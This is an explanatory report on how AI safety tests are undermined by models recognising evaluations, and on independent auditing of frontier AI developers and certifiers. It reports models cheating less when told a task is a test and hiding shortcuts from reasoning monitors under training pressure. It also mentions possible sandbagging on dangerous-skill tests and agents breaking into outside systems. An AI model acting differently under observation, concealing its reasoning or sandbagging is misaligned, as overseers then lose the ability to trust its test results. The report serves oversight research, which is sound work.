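Anthropic now examines its models' internal activity for signs that treating a situation as a test affects their behaviour. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews records of the company's safety tests, and a judge model scores each record. In 43 percent of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the forum post that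 collects these figures, criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. This is a serious omission because the 43 percent could consist mostly of harmless changes of approach, or of cases in which the model behaved well only because it seemed to be under test.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from changing what a model believes about its situation. In November 2026, a researcher writing as peralice gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut this to 7 percent. The same line reduced cheating by the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

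If that held generally, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating almost fivefold. But the experiment took a couple of days, the comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line may also have hinted that somebody would disapprove of cheating, as well as revealing the test. Still, Fable 5.2 did exploit a flaw in another task's scoring that nobody had planted as a trap, which fits the idea that the model had become better at spotting traps and not simply more honest.

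Other researchers have suppressed a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity during a test, and it behaved as it did with real users. The experiment is a good check on the method because the researchers had created the difference themselves and knew how the model behaved with real users. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

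The same summary also cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that when reasoning models remark that they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. The Fable results suggest that the findings may differ because the effect varies by model, since two successive models from one company reacted very differently to the same sentence. A certifier would therefore need to measure the effect again for each new model. Recognition alone can stop an assessment, as when one outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

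### Penalising what a model writes

A certifier could read a model's written reasoning to find out why it behaved well, but this can fail if training has penalised what the model writes there. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

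According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent during the run, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Solutions with the typical features of a shortcut also became 26 percent more common.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the 26 percent rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and mentioned 80. A certifier who counted the shortcuts the model mentioned would think it had improved slightly, although it was taking more shortcuts and the number it didn't mention had risen from 11 to 46. A certifier who searched only for words associated with cheating would think it had improved more.

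This was one small run, and not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the fall. The result also agrees with *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, which found that mild pressure on written reasoning could improve behaviour, but too much taught models to hide their intentions while they kept cheating.

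Certifiers can still learn from a model's reasoning. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, and an admission is still good evidence that the model took a shortcut. The lack of an admission is much weaker evidence that it didn't, particularly if training has penalised admissions. So a certifier needs to know how the developer trained the reasoning, intentionally or not, and should compare the reasoning with what the model actually did. That comparison won't always help. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

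### How this differs from emissions software

A developer who enters a special version of a model in a leaderboard acts much like a carmaker who prepares a car for its test. Evaluation awareness, however, can arise without anyone at the company wanting it. The developer of a test-aware model could truthfully deny having built a defeat device, and might not know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

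Volkswagen's device was also a set of explicit conditions, which outsiders found in the code. A model's ability to recognise tests is part of what it has learned about the world, and no particular line of code contains it. Removing this ability might be impossible without making the model worse at understanding ordinary requests.

The direction of the error is also less predictable than in Volkswagen's case, where the software always made the car look cleaner. An AI model may behave better in a test, but Li and colleagues note that it may also behave worse because it treats the test as having no real consequences, or may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. A certifier therefore can't just apply a standard discount to the score.

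Anthropic tells its models that they may point out a suspected test but should behave the same way regardless, a remedy with no real counterpart in the diesel case. If a model did this reliably, its test results could be trusted even if it recognised every test. But confirming this consistency is hard without some evidence of how the model behaves in situations it takes to be real.

### Better ways to test

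Unannounced tests help less with AI models than with factories, because a model gets no advance notice of most tests anyway and recognises them from their content. Keeping the questions secret is more useful against developers, who can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of "double-blind" tests in cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). These tests could keep the questions secret, but the model might still recognise that it was being tested.

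More realistic tests make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, and current tests could be much more realistic. On some of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, three of the strongest models labeled an average of more than 83 percent of the questions as tests. One promising method, from OpenAI researchers, takes a real conversation, removes the last answer and has the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after nine messages were replaced, and affected how test-like the conversation seemed. Conversations with an earlier model from the same family would be a better source. Realism matters most, and is hardest to achieve, in tests of whether a model would cause a disaster, because testers cannot let a real one happen.

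Monitoring a model in use is the nearest equivalent to testing cars on the road, and enough data is much easier to collect than for robotaxis. By the 3/*r* rule used for robotaxi deaths, about three million conversations without a failure would rule out a failure rate of one in a million, and a popular model will soon have that many. But failures are harder to recognise than crashes, and the developer holds the records. Monitoring also begins only after people have started to rely on the model, so it is better for deciding whether to withdraw an approval than whether to grant one.

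Inspecting a model's internal activity before release could help, especially if investigators can suppress its recognition that it is being tested and then repeat the test. However, suppressing that recognition could also change something else and make the model misbehave for reasons unrelated to the test. Developers could check for this by using the method on models with known hidden behaviour, as Hua and colleagues did. An outside certifier would need access to the model's internals to do any of this.

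Without that access, a certifier can still run the same task with and without a line saying that it is a test, as peralice did. A large difference in behaviour is a clear warning, but the absence of one is harder to interpret, because the model may behave consistently or may have recognised the test both times.

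## Outside auditors of frontier AI developers in 2026

Outsiders can examine a model's internal activity or the records of its use inside a company only if the developer lets them. In September 2026, six American companies promised to hire outside auditors. In October, one of them, Anthropic, began to give a team of outsiders almost the same access as its own staff. These arrangements are voluntary, and none gives an auditor the power to stop a model's release.

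### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX owns. The two-page accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevents them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

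The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, after a meeting with the companies. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

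The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore comes a month before the deadline for the standards. Auditors normally check a company against standards that someone else wrote. Here each company chooses its auditor, presumably pays it, and sets its own minimum standards, so a company that sets low standards could get a clean report from an honest auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could, for instance, hire the firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor with an obvious interest, argues that a credible market would stop careless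 auditors from undercutting careful ones.

The worry about undercutting is reasonable, since Gujarat's factories paid auditors far less than a proper audit cost. But Stigler would also have expected established firms to ask the state to set entry requirements. Strict accreditation could shut out small research groups that understand the models better than any accounting firm. Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything.

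The government has announced no way to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The FAA delegated work on the 747-400's flight management system for much the same reason. Unlike the FAA, the White House has not kept formal approval for itself. The accord most resembles third-party certification, except that a company doesn't need the certificate to release a model.

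### One review in detail

Anthropic used outside reviewers before it signed the accord. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there are several barriers to a catastrophe caused by its models. It judges that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour without anyone noticing is very unlikely. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it in most of the scenarios considered. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that the models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review of the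 assessment by Claude, which can't count as an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or on training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

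This agreement gives little reason to trust the next model. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm may be followed within months by one that can. If METR had instead found that the safeguards worked well, that finding might have carried over, at least in part.

METR also saw evidence that the public did not. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and outsiders would not have known this without METR. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it.

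METR was also not confident that the method would have detected a higher risk. The numbers in the following example are invented because nobody knows the real ones, which is a large part of the problem. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. If the method gives a verdict of "low" 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 60 percent of the time when it is high, that verdict reduces the reader's estimate only to about 14 percent. If the method gave a "low" verdict just 5 percent of the time when the risk is high, the same verdict would reduce the estimate to about 1 percent.

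### Access and publication

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter their conclusions. METR worked on different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside four companies, and for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which it published in November 2026.

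| METR's work | What it examined | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Risks from AI agents in use inside the companies | Redact information, or leave without public notice; no right to approve the report |
| October review on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| November review on automated research | The internal report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

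A veto can distort the evidence even when the company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews that the company allowed. A right to leave quietly has a similar effect, since the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish an unflattering review. METR concluded in another review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

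In the November review, METR also disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had updated it since the previous report. METR published the review almost four months after 15 July, too late to affect how Anthropic handled those models over the summer.

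Anthropic's terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto publication of the team's risk analysis but can still require it to redact some sensitive information.

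### Who pays the evaluators

METR has said that AI companies did not pay for its earlier evaluations, although they provided free access to models and computing credits. This removes the most direct incentive found in Gujarat, which was payment by the audited company. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's cooperation, and a group whose reputation depends on privileged access risks damage to that reputation if a company shuts it out.

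Donations can create ties as well. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, discloses that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from personal gifts by Anthropic employees and 6 percent from personal gifts by OpenAI employees. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it took nothing from the companies themselves, had carried out no paid evaluations, and accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control. The donors may sincerely want strict oversight, but many AI company employees are wealthy because of their shares, and a damaging report could lower the shares' value.

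Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also uses Accenture as an evaluator, a consulting firm that partners with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on this work, so the arrangement may satisfy the criterion, but the firm would still have a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing its partner.

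METR's ties to AI companies are mostly social. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026), a critic, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR staff from auditing Anthropic. Kwak's work on cultural capture gives some reason for concern, especially now that METR's team has desks at Anthropic. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public, which is evidence against capture, but all of that criticism came before METR's team had worked there for any long period.

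### The EU AI Act

The EU has binding rules, but for most uses that its AI Act classes as high-risk, the maker assesses its own system. The maker checks the system against the Act's requirements, compiles the technical file and signs a declaration of compliance. Other high-risk systems need assessment by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

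| Kind of AI | Who assesses it | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure and most other listed high-risk uses | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies recognised EU standards; otherwise usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever must assess the product under its own safety law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
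| General-purpose models | The developer, though the Commission can run its own evaluation | Since 2 August 2025 for new models; the Commission could enforce them a year later |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone both dates, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Cars, aircraft and trains mostly stay under their own approval laws, so the Act would not have put a notified body between Tesla and RDW.

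A notified body can refuse a certificate, and where the law requires one, the maker cannot legally sell the product without it. This power is much stronger than anything in the White House accord. The Act also bars notified bodies from advising on the systems they assess or having an economic interest in them. But the maker still chooses the body and pays its fees, as carmakers did with the technical services that missed Volkswagen's software.

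Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, and for most listed uses the maker itself assesses whether the design meets this requirement. National authorities can investigate afterwards and order a system off the market.

Under the EU AI Act, developers don't need approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

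When the Commission appoints the experts, the developer does not choose its own examiner. But the Commission will often investigate a model only after people have started using it, and with far fewer staff who know the model than the developer has.

### State laws

American states have so far relied more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to state how far they used third-party evaluators. A developer can comply by stating that it used none, though having to disclose this gives it some encouragement to hire one. A developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill would have required yearly outside audits,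 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is also mainly a disclosure law.

New York City went further for narrower systems in 2023. Employers there can't use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. A tool could pass this test and still choose worse employees than a human recruiter would.

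### The case for starting with voluntary audits

Auditors need definite claims to check, and the study of catastrophic risk from AI may not be advanced enough to provide them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, companies report good scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other researchers could judge the evaluators as well as the companies and more easily spot an evaluator that was too friendly to the companies. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, but writes in a personal capacity.

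If Cotra is right, a law written now might force every developer to pass a bad test. Voluntary work could produce better tests first, and it can start immediately. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse over AI legislation, so without voluntary work there may be no outside examination in the short run.

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering records to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else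 as serious. METR needed no legal authority for this, but Anthropic had to be willing to share the records and publish what it found.

### The case against

Critics of these audits object mainly that the auditors lack power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. The comparison does fail on authority. A bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings, and they can report to an agency that can impose penalties. If METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, it can publish that view, subject to redactions, but it relies on Anthropic or somebody else to act on it.

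Bad publicity hurts a company that sells itself as careful, but companies that care less about their reputation for safety lose less from it, and they can choose evaluators who are less likely to embarrass them. An expert can understand the reservation in "low risk, mainly because the models are limited", but customers, investors and politicians are more likely to hear that independent auditors agreed with the company.

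Voluntary audits could also make binding rules less likely. The signatories left open turning the accord into law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". But Trump opposes new safety legislation and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. If all six companies produce favourable reports in 2027, opponents of a law can argue that the problem has been solved, even if the audits were poor.

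Both sides can be right, because an evaluator can be valuable as an investigator even if it should not act as a licensing authority. METR has given outsiders information they would not otherwise have had. Its criticisms are a good reason to keep giving it access to the companies, but also a good reason not to treat its agreement as permission to release a model, since its own reviewers doubted the method.

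These reviews also don't cover whether a model could safely replace a person in a particular job. METR asked whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe, and the accord's auditors will check a company's controls. A model could pass both kinds of review and still read X-rays worse than a radiologist. Skill at the job wouldn't establish safety either, since a model that outperformed every radiologist might behave dangerously when it had access to a company's computers. A hospital that wanted to replace its radiologists with a model would need somebody to compare the two on the same patients, and none of these auditors has been hired to do that.

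## What independence a certifier of AI superiority claims would need

Suppose a company offers a hospital an AI model that reads X-rays. The company says the hospital can let the model work alone because it misreads 1.6 percent of X-rays, while radiologists misread 2 percent. A certifier would have to check this claim. The certifier needs to be more independent the more easily a company could get the same figure from a model that is no better than the radiologists.

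### How a useless model could pass

A fair test has to be large because both error rates are low. If the model and the radiologists read separate sets of X-rays, each has to read roughly

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.016 × 0.984) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300

The 0.004 is the difference between the two error rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of this size, so a model that really is this good would still fail one test in five. In a typical test the radiologists would make about 346 mistakes and the model 277.

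The company could run the test several times and report only the best result. The formula assumes a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, so a useless model has a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly better. With five independent tests, that chance rises to 12 percent. A one-sided test, which checks only whether the model is better, needs just 13,700 X-rays on each side, but a useless model passes it 5 percent of the time, and the best of five attempts passes 23 percent of the time.

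A company could get the certification it wants even from honest certifiers, by hiring five and publishing only the most favourable report. Paying the certifiers from a neutral fund wouldn't prevent this. To prevent it, certifiers must register every test before it starts and be free to publish the result.

The company could also have the model decline difficult X-rays. Suppose radiologists make 400 mistakes on 20,000 X-rays, an error rate of 2 percent, and 100 of those mistakes are on 1,000 X-rays that the model declines. A model exactly as good as the radiologists would make 300 mistakes on the remaining 19,000, an error rate of 1.6 percent. A certifier with access to the raw data would see that X-rays were missing, and one that controlled the test design would compare the model and the radiologists on the same set.

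A certifier that controls the test's design also stops the company from comparing its model with radiologists exhausted by a night shift. Keeping the test cases secret stops the company from training the model on the answers. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary American government programme, tests models on data that their developers haven't seen. If the company passes the test with one version and sells another, only a later check on the version in use will reveal the switch.

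These tricks can work even when the certifier is honest. Rules about payment and staff ties still matter, because a certifier who notices the missing X-rays must also be willing to report them.

### The parts of independence

The table lists ten parts of independence, each with an existing rule that does something similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal for such audits so far, includes several of these rules as precedents.

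| Part | Failure it prevents | Existing rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the certifier | The company picks the most lenient one | The Sarbanes–Oxley Act gives independent directors the choice of a listed American company's auditor | An outsider may choose a certifier who doesn't know the technology |
| Who pays | The certifier softens its findings to keep a client | Audit rules treat a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees as a threat to independence | Few certifiers could stay under the limit with so few large AI developers |
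| Staff ties and equity | Examiners hope for a job or a higher share price | Former FAA inspectors can't represent manufacturers before the agency for two years | The rule excludes some of the few experts |
| Access to systems and raw data | The company shows only its good records | Financial auditors can qualify or withhold their opinion if they can't get enough evidence | Trade secrets or patients' data may leak |
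| Control of test design | The company picks easy cases or weak human competition | The FAA is supposed to design the tests that delegates oversee | The certifier needs its own specialists |
| Freedom to publish | Bad results disappear | The Federal Railroad Administration publishes railways' monthly inspection reports with its own analysis | Some details could help rivals or attackers |
| Power to refuse or withdraw | The company ignores a bad result | A European notified body can refuse a certificate that the law requires | A mistaken refusal keeps out a better machine |
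| Checks on the certifier | A careless certifier goes unnoticed | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed American companies | Somebody has to pay for a second examination |
| Liability | A careless certifier loses nothing | Investors can sue an auditor over misleading accounts in an American share offering | Small certifiers may avoid the riskiest systems |
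| Re-examination after updates | The company changes the product after approval | European aviation firms must seek an amended approval if changes mean they no longer meet the requirements | Testing never ends |

Neutral funding isn't enough if the company still selects the certifier. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund started by their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. That arrangement could give developers influence over the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies, as software now assigns Gujarat's pollution auditors, companies would no longer select their own certifiers.

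The access a certifier needs depends on the claim. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, describes a draft European rule that would let evaluators of general-purpose models inspect a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), the computers that run it, and anything the developer's employees can see. The X-ray comparison needs less. Hospitals have the images and can find out later which readings were wrong, so a certifier could build most of the test without the developer. The certifier would still need the developer's records to check whether the model had trained on the images, and access to the model's internals to look for signs that it distinguished the test from ordinary use.

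Liability could make certifiers careful, but a small non-profit could not pay for even a fraction of the harm that a widely used model might cause. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would turn down the riskiest systems, or that a developer would sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, provided that at least one of the developer and the auditor always remains liable.

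After each update, the certifier can re-examine the model with fewer than 17,300 X-rays by having the old and new versions read the same images, because the two will agree on most of them. Suppose that, out of all the X-rays, the new version misreads 0.6 percent that the old one read correctly, and correctly reads 0.2 percent that the old one misread. Its error rate has risen by 0.4 percentage points, back to 2 percent, and about 3,900 X-rays would usually be enough to detect the increase. The certifier should also repeat some readings, because a model can answer the same question differently by chance, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out.

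### Frontier AI Auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outsiders use non-public information to verify leading AI developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. Miles Brundage, who led the work, co-founded a non-profit that promotes such audits (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). Several other contributors work for organisations that could carry out these audits.

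The proposal covers whole companies because an accurate audit of one model can mislead. For example, a developer may use a riskier model internally or change the filters around a model after the audit.

Its independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. Audit firms should avoid depending on one client and keep audits separate from consulting. Staff should wait before moving between auditors and developers, in either direction. Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company they audit, but other team members need only disclose theirs, because so many experts own such shares. Someone who has recently left a developer could still do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor. These compromises are probably necessary for now, but they let people with a financial interest produce some of the evidence.

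Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Any intentional concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
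| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

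They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible and thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if investment began soon.

An AAL-1 audit takes most of what the company says at face value, so it could easily miss that a developer ran five tests and reported only one. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to catch companies selecting their favourable results. It seems the lowest level a certifier should accept before a hospital stops using radiologists. The requirement that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit begins only at AAL-3.

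Brundage and colleagues want progress away from company-paid audits by the end of 2026, but they don't recommend a replacement because there is too little evidence about which would work. They also note that nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and they estimate that only a few hundred people at specialist organisations work full time on evaluating its safety.

The proposal also leaves out companies that only use a developer's model, which would include most hospitals. It calls for separate assessments of how AI behaves in particular high-risk settings, and the X-ray comparison would be one such assessment.

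### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations of AI. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist. The forum's founding members include METR, Transluce and RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

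Under the AEF-1 standard, evaluators choose their own methods, can't accept payment that depends on their findings, and must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, helped write the standard and has explained how it applies the rules. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was insufficient. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs. Developers see its reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove bad results. SecureBio also states whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

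Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1. It keeps one set of tasks entirely private and regularly compares a model's scores on that set with the model's scores on the other tasks. A model that does much better on the tasks SecureBio has shared may have trained on them. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't work on individual questions. Both practices would be useful in the X-ray test.

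Bak-Coleman's hostile review, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that the AEF-1 standard has serious loopholes. It says the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules on family ties are lax. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review but doesn't expressly forbid control by one, and an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These would be real gaps, and a check on job offers would be easy to add, but they are not evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

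Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence an evaluator, a pressure that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. A legal right of access for evaluators could remove this pressure, which disclosure can't do.

Confidential contracts make it hard for outsiders to tell whether an evaluator is independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to study 12 evaluation projects, but had to rely on outward signs of independence because the contract terms were confidential.

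The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) proposes stricter rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these rules, developers should not own or govern the evaluators, or have other significant commercial business with them. A consulting firm that helps customers adopt a developer's model would probably fail that last condition. The letter also proposes that each developer admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. This would make it harder for a developer to present one favourable report as the experts' view.

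### Government testers, private regulators and insurers

Most governments rely on developers to assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions, of which 90 relied on self-assessment and 30 allowed or required an independent third party. The requirements for independence came mostly from rules on financial supervision and data protection, not from laws written for AI.

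Government testing is the most direct alternative. A public agency doesn't need the developer's fees, can keep test cases secret, and could have a legal right of access. Hiring is harder, and though the British government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, its American counterpart has much less. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. They prefer private auditors under a public body like the PCAOB, which would approve auditors, inspect their work and could revoke their credentials.

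Another proposal, from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, would have the government set an acceptable level of risk and license private regulators to find efficient ways of meeting it. Competition among these regulators might produce better tests than a single agency would. But if developers choose their regulator, they can look for a lenient one, as carmakers could among Europe's approval authorities. The government could revoke the licence of a regulator whose companies cause too much harm, but that would come too late to prevent a rare disaster.

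Insurers have a better reason to want accurate answers, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. An insurer-funded institute's analysis of Waymo's crashes shows that insurers can fund good safety research. However, an insurer can profitably cover a dangerous product by charging more for it. It also has little financial reason to consider losses above the policy's limit. If the policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses no more in a $10 billion disaster than in a $100 million one. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the ordinary risks of using AI better than the highly uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

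The X-ray claim could use parts of all three. A public agency could hold the secret images, assign private testers and keep the power to refuse certification. Insurers' claims data could provide a later check on whether mistakes fell. A developer would find it harder to influence all of them than one certifier it had hired.

### Expertise, delay and capture

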